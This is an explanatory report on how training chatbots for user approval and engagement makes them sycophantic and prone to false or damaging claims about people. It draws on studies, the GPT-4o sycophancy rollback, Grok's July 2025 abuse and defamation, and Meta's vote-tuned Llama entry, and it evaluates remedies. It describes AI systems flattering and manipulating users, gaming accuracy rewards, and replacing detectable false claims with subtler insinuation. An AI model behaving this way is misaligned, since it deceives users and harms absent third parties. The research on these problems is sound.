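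The community's verdict does not prove who was right, because the people on Reddit had also heard only one side and their judgements reflect that forum's norms. But they had the same text as the models and reached the opposite conclusion, so the models' support did not come from better evidence.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or not.

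After the live chats, participants who had talked to the sycophantic version felt 25% more in the right than the others and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at up to 62% and 28%. When participants wrote a letter to the other person, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one.

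People trusted the advice less when they were told it came from an AI than when they believed it came from a human, but it influenced them just as much. Some described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair".

A sycophantic reply can disadvantage an absent person without saying anything false. Sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. A reply that leaves out what Venn might say in her defence may contain no factual errors and still leave the reader more convinced of her guilt. The study did not test for this effect, since it measured how participants judged their own behaviour and not whether they believed an accusation.

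Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to return. A developer who trained a model on ratings or return visits could therefore make it more sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues think training for immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic, but they didn't test this in their experiments.

The comparison also exaggerates how much people like flattery, because the only alternative was a reply that disapproved of them, with no neutral option. When the researchers tried neutral replies, people often took them as approval. A developer could therefore make the chatbot's replies neutral and still leave the user thinking that it agrees with him about Venn.

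### A warm style without an approval reward

Developers can make a model more agreeable without using ratings. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, rewrote the replies in a set of real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the new versions. This was supervised fine-tuning, so an engagement-based reward in the experiment can't have caused the drop in accuracy or the rise in sycophancy. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), notes that accuracy fell without any training on feedback or preferences.

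The researchers tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm versions gave wrong answers 7.43 percentage points more often on average. When the user also stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the gap grew to 11 points. The researchers report increases of 10 to 30 points in the abstract, but the averages for the four tests lie between 4.9 and 8.6.

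To check whether any further training would have reduced accuracy, they trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models stayed about as accurate as the originals or improved. This is a useful control, although warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth. Instructing a model to be warm, rather than training it to be, also reduced accuracy, but by less and not as consistently.

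When users expressed sadness along with their question, the gap between the warm and original versions rose to 11.9 points. Anger made no clear difference. A warm model may therefore be more likely to agree with a false accusation against a colleague if the user sounds hurt than if the user is calm, while an angry tone may have no such effect. This would need to be tested separately, because the test questions had factual answers and did not involve personal disputes.

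Cheng and colleagues found that a friendly, human tone did not change how strongly a reply influenced people. This does not contradict Ibrahim and colleagues' result, because Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of finished replies but kept the message the same, while Ibrahim and colleagues changed the model that wrote the replies. Warm wording may do little by itself to persuade a reader, but training a model to use it can still change what the model asserts.

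Other research from 2026 suggests that models still give way to users. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Claude and DeepSeek on 200 diagnostic cases, with and without a misleading cue.

| Chatbot | No cue | Misleading cue | Misleading cue with authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 57.5% correct | 43.5% | 28.5% |
| Gemini | 65.0% | 53.0% | 32.5% |
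| Grok | 58.5% | 50.5% | 39.5% |
| Claude | 53.5% | 39.0% | 33.0% |

A model might agree more with an accuser who claims authority, such as by saying they are the club's auditor, than with an ordinary member. The study supports this only by analogy, because it covers medical diagnoses and doesn't establish a link to a reward.

### Three replies to an accusation of theft

Suppose a member of a rowing club's committee writes to a chatbot about his colleague Orla Venn. After a regatta, £200 disappeared from the cash tin. She was the last person in the office and has avoided him since. He is sure she took it and asks whether he should tell the other members. The chatbot has no other information about the matter.

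A model might reply, "Orla clearly took the money. People who do this have usually done it before, so the club should check the earlier accounts too." This states the theft as fact and implies there were others, but the evidence supports neither claim. Splitting the reply into claims and checking each one, as described earlier, should catch the accusation.

Another reply reads, "I understand why you feel betrayed. You know her, and your instincts are telling you something. The members deserve to know." A claim-by-claim check may find nothing false in this reply, because it never states that Venn stole anything. But it treats the user's suspicion as a good enough reason to spread the accusation, and it gives him no reason to doubt it.

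The third reply reads, "Being the last person in the office doesn't show that she took it. Who else has a key, and could someone have banked the cash already? Check that, and ask her privately, before you tell anyone." It takes the missing money seriously and separates what the user saw from what he concluded.

| Reply | Asserts | Endorses | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Orla clearly took the money" | Theft, and hints at earlier thefts | The accusation and a wider search | Nothing |
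| "Your instincts are telling you something" | Nothing checkable about Venn | The suspicion and telling the members | Nothing |
| "Who else has a key?" | That the evidence is incomplete | Looking into the loss | The step from being present to being guilty |

The third reply is better because it fits the evidence, not because it is kinder to Venn. Replying "Orla would never steal" would be as unsupported as the first reply. If the user had seen her put the notes in her bag, the right answer would be different. A model that learned to defend absent people would also get many disputes wrong.

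A tester can check for endorsement by describing the same events from both sides. In one conversation the committee member accuses Venn, and in another Venn writes that he is spreading lies about her. If the model tells each of them to trust their instincts and warn the others, it is following the speaker rather than the evidence. The test works even when the tester does not know who took the money.

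Liang and colleagues' shop assistant gave answers like the first reply, asserting things it had no information about. Cheng and colleagues measured something closer to the second, although their models endorsed what users had done more than users' suspicions of others. Neither study shows how often a model trained on user approval would give either reply to a real accusation.

### Are simulated users too easy to please?

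Williams and colleagues used models following instructions in place of real users, which is an obvious objection to their results. In most settings, the same model wrote the replies and rated them, so it may have rewarded arguments that would not convince a person. Some of the situations were also artificial. The booking tool always failed, and in the advice setting, users who took the risk always enjoyed it and then gave better ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to show what can happen in plausible settings, not how often it happens.

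Their main answer is the 2% result, that only a few real users have to behave like the simulated ones, as long as the model can recognise them. But the simulation rated every conversation, whereas real users rarely do. In Han and colleagues' data from Meta, about one reply in a thousand received a "Love" reaction. At that rate, a million replies would produce 1,000 reactions. If the susceptible 2% reacted as often as everyone else, about 20 of those would come from them, which is probably too few to teach a model a subtle distinction. A service with a billion replies would get about 20,000 from them, so the risk may depend on the size of the service.

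Williams and colleagues also cite Wen and colleagues' work with real people, arguing that paid judges should be harder to manipulate than users because the model knows nothing about the individual judge and can't adapt to him. If the model can mislead judges anyway, users should be at greater risk. This argument is persuasive about targeting, but Wen and colleagues' judges faced difficult questions under time pressure, and someone asking about a quarrel at work may find bad advice easier to recognise than a flawed program.

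Real people have less extreme preferences than the simulated users. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study preferred endorsement to criticism, but those in Naveed and Fain's study rated openly sycophantic versions no higher than an ordinary one. The two results are compatible if people mainly dislike being contradicted.

Real users may also know the person they accuse. The committee member would probably notice if the chatbot invented a criminal record for Venn, but he is much less likely to object when it praises his own instincts, because the praise contains nothing he could check.

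## What has optimising for engagement done in deployed chatbots?

Millions of people give popular chatbots their approval every day, so the companies that run them don't need to simulate it. In 2025, OpenAI, xAI and Meta each had to explain why a model had gone too far to please people. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' ratings, xAI blamed written instructions, and Meta had entered a specially tuned model in a public vote.

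### OpenAI's reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, to limit the damage, OpenAI edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

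OpenAI gave two explanations for GPT‑4o's sycophancy. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback. In the second, dated 2 May, it listed several changes that it had combined in one update, including fresher data, a different use of memory (the details ChatGPT keeps about a user between conversations), and a new reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

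An example with invented scores shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering reply 3 points higher. If the thumbs reward has a weight of w and the primary reward has the rest, the candid reply leads by

(1 − w) · 1 − w · 3 = 1 − 4w.

With the thumbs reward weighted at 20%, the candid reply still leads by 0.2 points. Suppose another change, such as different training data, makes the primary reward slightly worse at recognising flattery, so that it scores the candid reply only 0.7 points higher instead of 1. Without the thumbs reward, the candid reply would still lead by 0.7. With both changes, its lead becomes 0.8 × 0.7 − 0.2 × 3 = −0.04. Training then starts to favour flattery, which a team would miss if it tested each change separately.

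Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the actual reward weights, and the company did not blame the thumbs reward alone. It called its explanation an early assessment and wrote that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. A system message may also have contributed. *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* (2025), a Georgetown Law brief by four former US government technologists, reports that the OpenAI model designer Aidan McLaughlin wrote on X that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI published no comparison separating the message's effect from that of training.

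### Why OpenAI released the update

The update generally did well on OpenAI's fixed test questions, including those about behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but their testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. No release test measured sycophancy either. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

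The A/B test was a weak check on this change because it partly measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new reward had trained the model to optimise. The model could therefore have scored well even if its answers had not improved.

OpenAI described sycophancy but did not report that the update made ChatGPT say more false things about people. Neither account includes a hallucination result for the update, and at the time OpenAI used its hallucination tests mostly to track overall progress rather than to block releases. The examples in Georgetown Law's brief mostly concern users' own ideas and decisions. ChatGPT praised one user who had stopped taking medication and told another that he was a divine messenger. A model that fuels a user's anger might also support accusations against the person the user is angry with, but neither OpenAI nor Georgetown Law describes such a case.

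OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to try some updates on volunteers first. It planned to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily, which might discourage flattery that people tire of but is still an engagement-based reward. A user who never learns that a claim about Orla Venn was false may stay satisfied for years. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification.

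Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from single replies instead of pairs of replies, and that GPT-4o learned to exploit it because it was the easiest reward to raise. OpenAI has confirmed that the reward existed, but its accounts contain neither detail. Georgetown Law links the episode to earlier cuts in OpenAI's safety staff, a connection OpenAI did not make.

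Lambert rejects the view that OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose. He has spoken to people who train models' behaviour at leading companies, and he writes that increasing user retention "isn't remotely on their radar". That may be true of them, but in its published account of its AI characters, Meta treats engagement as the main measure of success.

He also quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the reply. A thumbs-up always comes from the person who wrote the prompt, whereas a paid annotator who isn't involved in the quarrel might rate the same answer differently.

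### Grok's instruction to be engaging

Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies in public on the social network X when someone tags it in a post. On 8 July 2025, it spent hours praising Hitler and abusing individuals. *Groks instructies*, a Dutch web page that reproduces xAI's full explanation, records that a code change by the company late the previous evening had added old instructions to Grok's prompt. They stayed there for 16 hours, until xAI switched the bot off.

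xAI then experimented with the instructions to find out which lines had caused the abuse. Willison (2025) quotes the three it identified. In one, xAI told Grok to speak its mind without fear of offending "people who are politically correct", and in another, to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering. The third began "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging". According to xAI, these lines sometimes led Grok to ignore its core values in order to engage the user, and to reinforce any views already in a thread, including hate speech.

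This is evidence that an instruction to be engaging can contribute to abuse, but it does not separate the effect of that instruction from the effects of others. The third line also asked for human-sounding replies without repetition, and xAI did not publish a result for "keep it engaging" alone. Another old instruction would have made false claims harder to check by prohibiting links and citations, but xAI did not count it among the causes.

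In an August letter answering questions from members of Congress, which Jewish Insider obtained, xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, wrote that the instructions had caused the bot "to prioritize engagement over responsible behavior". She added that the model's parameters, training data and fine-tuning had not changed. If this is right, xAI had instructed an already trained model to be engaging rather than training it to be. The company could therefore remove the cause by deleting the instructions, whereas OpenAI had to replace its model. xAI then simulated the posts that had triggered the abuse to confirm that the problem was gone.

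Lim's answer does not show which rewards shaped Grok before July. In an earlier statement, quoted in Bianet's *Turkish court orders ban on Grok over profane responses*, xAI thanked "the millions of users on X" for helping it see where training could improve. Users' complaints may therefore have influenced later training, but the statement does not show that xAI used likes or ratings as a reward.

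Reporters have also pointed to a different set of instructions. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI updated Grok's public instructions a few days before the incident to tell it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. A similar line remained afterwards, with the condition that such claims have good evidence, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The Decoder infers that the whole controversy stems from Musk's efforts to give Grok his own political views, but xAI gave a narrower explanation. Grok's posts blamed "Elon's recent tweaks", but a chatbot's account of how its developer has changed it is unreliable.

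### The people Grok attacked

The best-documented target is Will Stancil, a lawyer and political analyst in Minnesota. In *Minnesota political analyst Will Stancil faces disturbing threats from X chatbot Grok* (The Minnesota Star Tribune, 2025), he describes how users asked Grok for violent scenes about him and Grok wrote graphic rape fantasies. By his count, there were hundreds of such posts. *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2025) includes a letter to Musk in which members of Congress reproduced two posts about "Will", one of which gave instructions for breaking into his home.

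These posts were abuse rather than false claims, so an accuracy test would miss them. Stancil also describes a "feeding frenzy" in which users kept asking for something more extreme. A reward based on the number of replies would have scored those posts highly, although there is no evidence that xAI used such a reward.

Other posts did contain factual claims. PAP's *Polish deputy PM outraged by tweets published by Musk's AI model* reports offensive posts about Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, his rival Jarosław Kaczyński and the late Pope John Paul II, all in answer to users' questions. According to Polskie Radio, Grok called Tusk a traitor and alleged that he was demanding a recount after losing the 2025 presidential election. Tusk did not run in that election. In September, Standerski (2025), a secretary of state at Poland's digital ministry, told members of parliament that Grok had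 produced "pomówienia", or defamatory accusations. He did not say which posts he meant.

Prosecutors in Ankara said that Grok had generated offensive remarks about President Erdoğan, the republic's founder Atatürk and the Prophet Muhammad. A court then ordered a ban on Grok, Bianet reported.

Grok made its most damaging factual claim about someone far less famous. CBS News reported that it identified a person in a screenshot as "Cindy Steinberg" and wrote that she was celebrating the deaths of children in floods in Texas. Jewish Insider traced the exchange to a since-deleted X account under that name. If the person in the picture did not write the account's posts, Grok falsely accused them of celebrating children's deaths. It would also have falsely accused any real Cindy Steinberg whom readers mistook for the author.

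### A Llama model tuned for votes

Popularity can also influence which version of a model a company puts forward. LMArena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena, ranks models by votes. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its new model Llama 4 Maverick, which came second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta released a different version to the public.

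LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). AINews reported that LMArena later tested the public version, which ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Meta said that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models. In January 2026, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, admitted that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

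The difference in rank suggests that tuning for votes can make a model much more popular, but these accounts don't explain how Meta did the tuning or establish whether the popular version was less accurate. Meta might have used a reward, examples to imitate or instructions. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the popular version's replies were longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons.

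LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests, with the prompts, replies and votes, so outsiders could search them for claims about named people. They would probably find too few to detect a rise from 1% to 2%, which would take about 2,300 replies per model. The collection would barely reach that number even if every published contest had been about a named person.

### What developers disclosed in 2026

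Of three publications from 2026 discussed earlier, only Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* describes using predicted user responses in training. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra and Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations describe user feedback only as material for tests and research.

A company that uses feedback in this way may or may not also train on it, so those two publications can't settle the question. None of the three gives a separate figure for false claims about named people.

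Training a model on data from a company's own products is different from rewarding it for engagement. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* records that Meta pre-trained Llama 4 partly on information from its products and services. Material from a social network may teach a model how people write about one another, and may include false rumours, but its use in training does not show that Meta rewarded the model for attracting likes.

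### What an outsider would need to trace a false claim to a reward

Outsiders can test the effect of a chatbot's instructions when the company publishes them. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters gave Grok its old instructions through the API and compared how it answered 41 political questions. They could not have tested OpenAI's thumbs-up and thumbs-down reward this way, because its effect is built into the model's parameters.

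To run the controlled comparison described earlier, an outsider would need two versions of GPT-4o that differ only in whether training included the thumbs reward. Both would need the same system prompt and no memory of earlier users. Comparing the April update with the previous version would not isolate the reward's effect, because OpenAI changed several things at once.

Access to the reward models would help to explain any difference in the two versions' claims about people. For a set of questions about named people, an auditor could write one accurate reply and one false, damaging reply to each question x, in the same style, and calculate

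D = average of [r(x, false reply) − r(x, accurate reply)].

A positive D means that the false replies receive a higher reward on average. If D is −0.5 for the primary reward and +1 for the thumbs reward, the combined D is positive once the thumbs reward has more than a third of the total weight. The auditor therefore also needs to know the weights. This calculation could reveal an incentive to defame people, but only the comparison between the two versions could show that the incentive had affected the model's replies.

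The auditor would also need the company's release records, because a developer can choose which version to release based on engagement without training on it. Georgetown Law asked which benchmarks OpenAI uses internally, how the April update performed on them and what result it needed before release. The records should also cover the versions OpenAI rejected and any false claims about people that its testers found in those versions.

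Regulators may be able to obtain some of this. In January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service. It also extended an existing investigation of the systems that recommend posts on X (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). But the Commission may never need to examine Grok's training, because a company can fail to assess a risk properly whether or not a reward caused the harm.

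Real conversations would show how often people ask about other people and whether they give false accusations a thumbs-up. But publishing such conversations could spread the accusations further. An auditor working inside the company could instead check the claims and publish only the error rates and the differences in reward.

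## Which remedies reduce false claims about people, and what do they cost in helpfulness?

Developers who find that a reward favours false claims about people can change the reward, let a fact check overrule it, or collect ratings later, when users know more. They can also leave training unchanged and check each reply before the user sees it.

Most tests of these remedies train or filter models for accuracy, in some cases on biographies, but without an engagement-based reward. They therefore can't show how well a remedy would work on a model also trained to win likes. The research on delayed ratings does start from user approval, but it concerns shopping advice.

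### Making "I don't know" worth more than an error

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes the scoring that encourages models to guess. A correct answer earns +1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1. The training method samples several answers to each question and compares each one's reward with the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

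Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. For example, a model asked why Orla Venn left her last job might sample two answers, "I don't know" and an invented theft. A two-valued reward gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, so both answers earn −1, neither has an advantage, and the model learns nothing from the pair. A three-valued reward gives 0 for "I don't know", which raises the pair's average to −0.5. "I don't know" then has a positive advantage and the invented theft a negative one. If the model sometimes answers correctly, it may instead sample a correct answer and "I don't know". The correct answer then has the positive advantage and "I don't know" the negative one, so the three-valued reward also discourages needless abstention.

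An answer with a chance p of being right earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, which beats the 0 for abstaining when p is above 50%. If a wrong answer costs λ points instead of 1, answering pays only when

p > λ / (1 + λ).

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, when given retrieved documents to answer factual questions from the CRAG dataset. The last three rows use three-valued rewards that differ only in the value they assign to abstaining.

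| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Two-valued reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Abstaining earns −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| Abstaining earns 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Abstaining earns +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The standard version had a rate of right answers 3.7 points lower than the two-valued reward, and a rate of wrong answers 20.1 points lower. Giving half a point for abstaining was a worse trade-off, since it lowered the rate of right answers by another 6.1 points and the rate of wrong answers by another 3.6. That might still be worthwhile if the wrong answers were accusations.

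Another small model, Qwen2.5 7B, lost more helpfulness when it answered from memory. Averaged over four sets of questions, its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%, but its right answers also fell, from 22.7% to 18.6%. Ordinary RLHF, which Wei, Yang and colleagues ran for comparison, left wrong answers at 62.5%.

Rewarding abstention can also make a model abstain too often. *KARL* (2026) reports that a model may abstain so much early in training that it never recovers. Once every sampled answer to a question is "I don't know", all the answers earn the same reward and the model has nothing to learn from. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives such failures mathematically. Two other papers adjust the reward for abstaining. In *TIAR* (2026), this reward ranges from +1 when every attempt at a question fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds. *To Answer or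 to Abstain* (2026) trains models that search the web, and lowers the reward for refusing when a model refuses more often than its estimated ability justifies.

These methods need training questions with known answers, which developers will rarely have for private people. The tendency to abstain may still carry over to questions about private people, since the TruthRL models were trained only on CRAG but also made fewer errors on the other three test sets. None of those tests was specifically about people.

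### Training on accurate biographies

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues had a model write ten short biographies of each of 355 well-known people and scored them with FActScore, the Wikipedia-based test described earlier. In each pair of biographies of the same person, they marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. They then trained the model directly on these preferences, using 296 of the people and keeping 59 for testing. The trained model's factual error rate was 58% lower than that of Llama-2-chat, a model of the same size that Meta had tuned with RLHF.

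A second version needed no reference text. It turned each claim into a question, asked a model that question 20 times, and measured confidence as the share of answers that matched the most common one. This method could be used for someone without a Wikipedia page, but a model that confuses Venn with a convicted namesake might give the same wrong answer all 20 times.

Training a model on more accurate biographies can make the ones it writes less accurate. *FLAME* (2024) describes training a model on biographies written with the help of retrieved documents, which were more accurate than the model's own. The model then wrote less accurately than it did after training on its own writing, probably because it had learned to include details it did not know.

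*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter reward on the model's own output. A reply earns 1 if a checking model finds nothing in it that contradicts the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The table compares this reward with two others for Qwen3-8B. The last column comes from AlpacaEval, which uses a model to judge how helpful replies are.

| Reward | False claims in biographies | AlpacaEval score |
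|---|---|---|
| No further training | 76.2% | 54.7 |
| Overall quality, rated by a model | 80.4% | 55.0 |
| Continuous score for supported claims | 51.7% | 42.2 |
| All or nothing | 45.8% | 53.9 |

Rewarding overall quality made the biographies slightly less accurate. This is only indirect evidence about user approval, because the ratings came from a model rather than from users. The all-or-nothing reward cut the average biography from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. False claims therefore fell from about 21 per biography to 5, although they still made up more than a third of the claims.

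On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the trained model abstained on 55.2% of questions and answered 26.8% incorrectly, down from 71.2% before training. When the researchers prompted it to make its best guess, it was as accurate as the original model, so the training had not erased its factual knowledge.

A model that invented an inquiry into missing money involving someone like Venn would still earn the full reward, because the claim is unsupported but not contradicted. Chen, Asai and colleagues also discarded training prompts for which they found fewer than three documents, which would exclude most questions about private people. A developer could instead require support for every damaging claim, but the model would then withhold true claims that nobody has published.

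### A veto instead of a weighted sum

A developer who still wants engagement can add a score for truth to the reward or use truth as a condition. Suppose a model writes two posts about the rowing club's accounts, each with ten factual claims. In the plain post, all ten are true, and readers' reactions earn it 0.4 out of 1. The sensational post has nine true claims and the false claim that Venn stole £200, and readers' reactions earn it 0.9. If the truth score is the share of true claims and both scores have equal weight, the posts earn

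plain: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.70
sensational: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.90.

The accusation wins easily, because it counts as just one error in ten. Truth would need more than 83% of the weight for the plain post to win, and a more popular accusation would require more still. A veto works differently:

reward = reader score if every claim passes the check, otherwise 0.

The plain post now earns 0.4 and the sensational one earns nothing, however much readers like it. A fixed penalty does not guarantee this. In the prosecutor experiment, a forged confession could gain more than the penalty took away.

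A veto depends on the accuracy of its check, and training can make that check less effective. In a hypothetical example, 90% of a model's false accusations are explicit, such as "Venn stole £200", and 10% are insinuations, such as "Members are asking why Venn suddenly has money". The check catches 99% of the explicit accusations but only 20% of the insinuations, so it catches 91% overall. About 90% of the false accusations that get through are insinuations. If the developer trains the model on the posts that pass, and its next false accusations have that mix, the same check catches only about 28% of them. Filtering had a similar effect in the booking experiment by Williams and colleagues, where subtle manipulation replaced false claims.

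Models can game accuracy rewards in several ways. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that models trained on the continuous score for supported claims could raise it by adding irrelevant facts or obvious generalities. When the researchers penalised drift from the original model too lightly, the all-or-nothing reward produced very short replies, which contain fewer errors but are unhelpful. A stronger penalty prevented this.

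Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, give a less favourable account of strict rewards. They compared a reward that paid only for replies in which every sentence had support with a softer sum:

0.5 · G + 0.4 · C + 0.1 · R.

G is 1 if every sentence has support and 0 otherwise. C measures how many of the points needed for a good answer are present. R is 1 if a judge prefers the reply to one by the original model. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B.

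| Reward | Replies with every sentence supported | Needed points covered | Wins in creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 21.4% | 45.9% | 20.8% |
| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 10.8% |
| Softer sum | 27.3% | 49.9% | 29.2% |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 37.6% |

The strict reward almost doubled the share of fully supported replies, but the model covered less and won half as many creative writing comparisons. Wang and colleagues prefer the softer sum. It produced a more useful model, but almost three-quarters of that model's replies still contained at least one unsupported sentence. They also write that multiplying coverage by the support score, so that low support cancels the credit for coverage, had the same weakness outside factual tasks as rewarding support alone.

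The two groups may disagree partly because their checks differed. Chen, Asai and colleagues penalized only contradictions, while Wang and colleagues penalized any unsupported sentence. Chen, Asai and colleagues also limited the loss of usefulness by stopping training if the score on any usefulness test fell by more than 10%.

Neither group tried a veto limited to damaging claims about identifiable people. Such a veto should reduce helpfulness less than a broader one, because most sentences in most replies contain no such claims. It would not affect the style of a story or the detail in a travel guide, so a developer could make it strict.

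### Asking users again when they know more

A rating given at the end of a chat reflects what the user believes, and the model's reply has shaped that belief. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether later ratings would teach a model to be more honest. In a simulated shop similar to the one described earlier, the buyer rates the conversation only after deciding whether to buy and learning whether the product meets their requirement, such as 8K resolution. A model simulates both the buyer and the outcome, so developers don't have to wait for real purchases.

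Training on later ratings works because the assistant can influence what the buyer expects but can't change the product. In the simulations, it improved both satisfaction and buyers' results, whereas training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction while buyers' results got worse.

The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people. They scored benefit as −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product at a good price.

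| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the facts (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the facts | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Honest advice barely lowered immediate ratings. The version trained on later ratings also did better on a general hallucination test, although this training covered only shopping. It scored 0.50, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for the version trained on immediate ratings, which was also trained only on shopping.

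False claims about people are harder to correct with later feedback, because users may never learn the truth. Someone who buys a television soon finds out its resolution. In the trial, people who bought nothing learned nothing new, and neither would a manager who rejects Venn because a chatbot called her a thief. With the invented scores used earlier for guesses about her last job, abstaining beats guessing only if users catch more than about 57% of errors. If asking users again a month later raised that share from 10% to 40%, guessing would still score 0.44 and abstaining 0.2. OpenAI's plan to give weight to long-term satisfaction has the same limit.

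A developer could avoid the delay by showing raters the result of a fact check before they rate a reply, but someone would have to find the facts. The person named in the reply often knows the facts but may not know about the claim. According to Fortune (2023), the Australian mayor Brian Hood heard about ChatGPT's bribery claim from members of the public.

### Checking sources before answering

Search almost eliminated errors for OpenAI's o3 on questions about people, but models can still make errors when they have documents to consult. In the TruthRL experiments, retrieval raised the untrained Llama's right answers from 32.1% to 37.7%, averaged over the four sets of questions. Its wrong answers also rose slightly, from 53.1% to 54.1%, while Qwen's fell from 61.4% to 46.5%. With both retrieval and the three-valued reward, Llama got 44.4% right and 18.8% wrong, so it used the documents better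 once it had learned to abstain.

Wang and colleagues' biography results show that training for accuracy may achieve little without documents. After training with the strict reward, fewer than 1% of the biographies Qwen3-4B wrote from memory had support for every sentence. When the model could read the person's Wikipedia article, training raised that share from about 15% to about 50%.

Citations let users check a claim if the source exists and is about the right person. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reports that ChatGPT supported its false harassment claim against the law professor Jonathan Turley with a Washington Post article that never existed. A system can prevent this by citing only pages it has retrieved. It also has to check that details such as age, town and occupation match, because a real court report about someone else with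 the same name makes a false accusation look more convincing.

Another method removes doubtful claims from a finished reply. As *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) explains, the developer first collects test questions with known answers and scores the model's confidence in each claim. For each question, the developer records the highest confidence given to a false claim. With 99 questions and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th-lowest of these values. The system then deletes claims that score below it. If new questions resemble the test questions, about 90% of the shortened replies should contain no false claim.

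*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) reports that such filtering could make GPT-4's replies correct 20% to 50% more often while keeping most of the claims. Filtering biographies proved harder. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) describes a version designed to work equally well for people with many or few Wikipedia readers, but it guarantees only that a biography contains at most three false claims, one of which could be an invented conviction.

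### A higher standard of evidence for accusations

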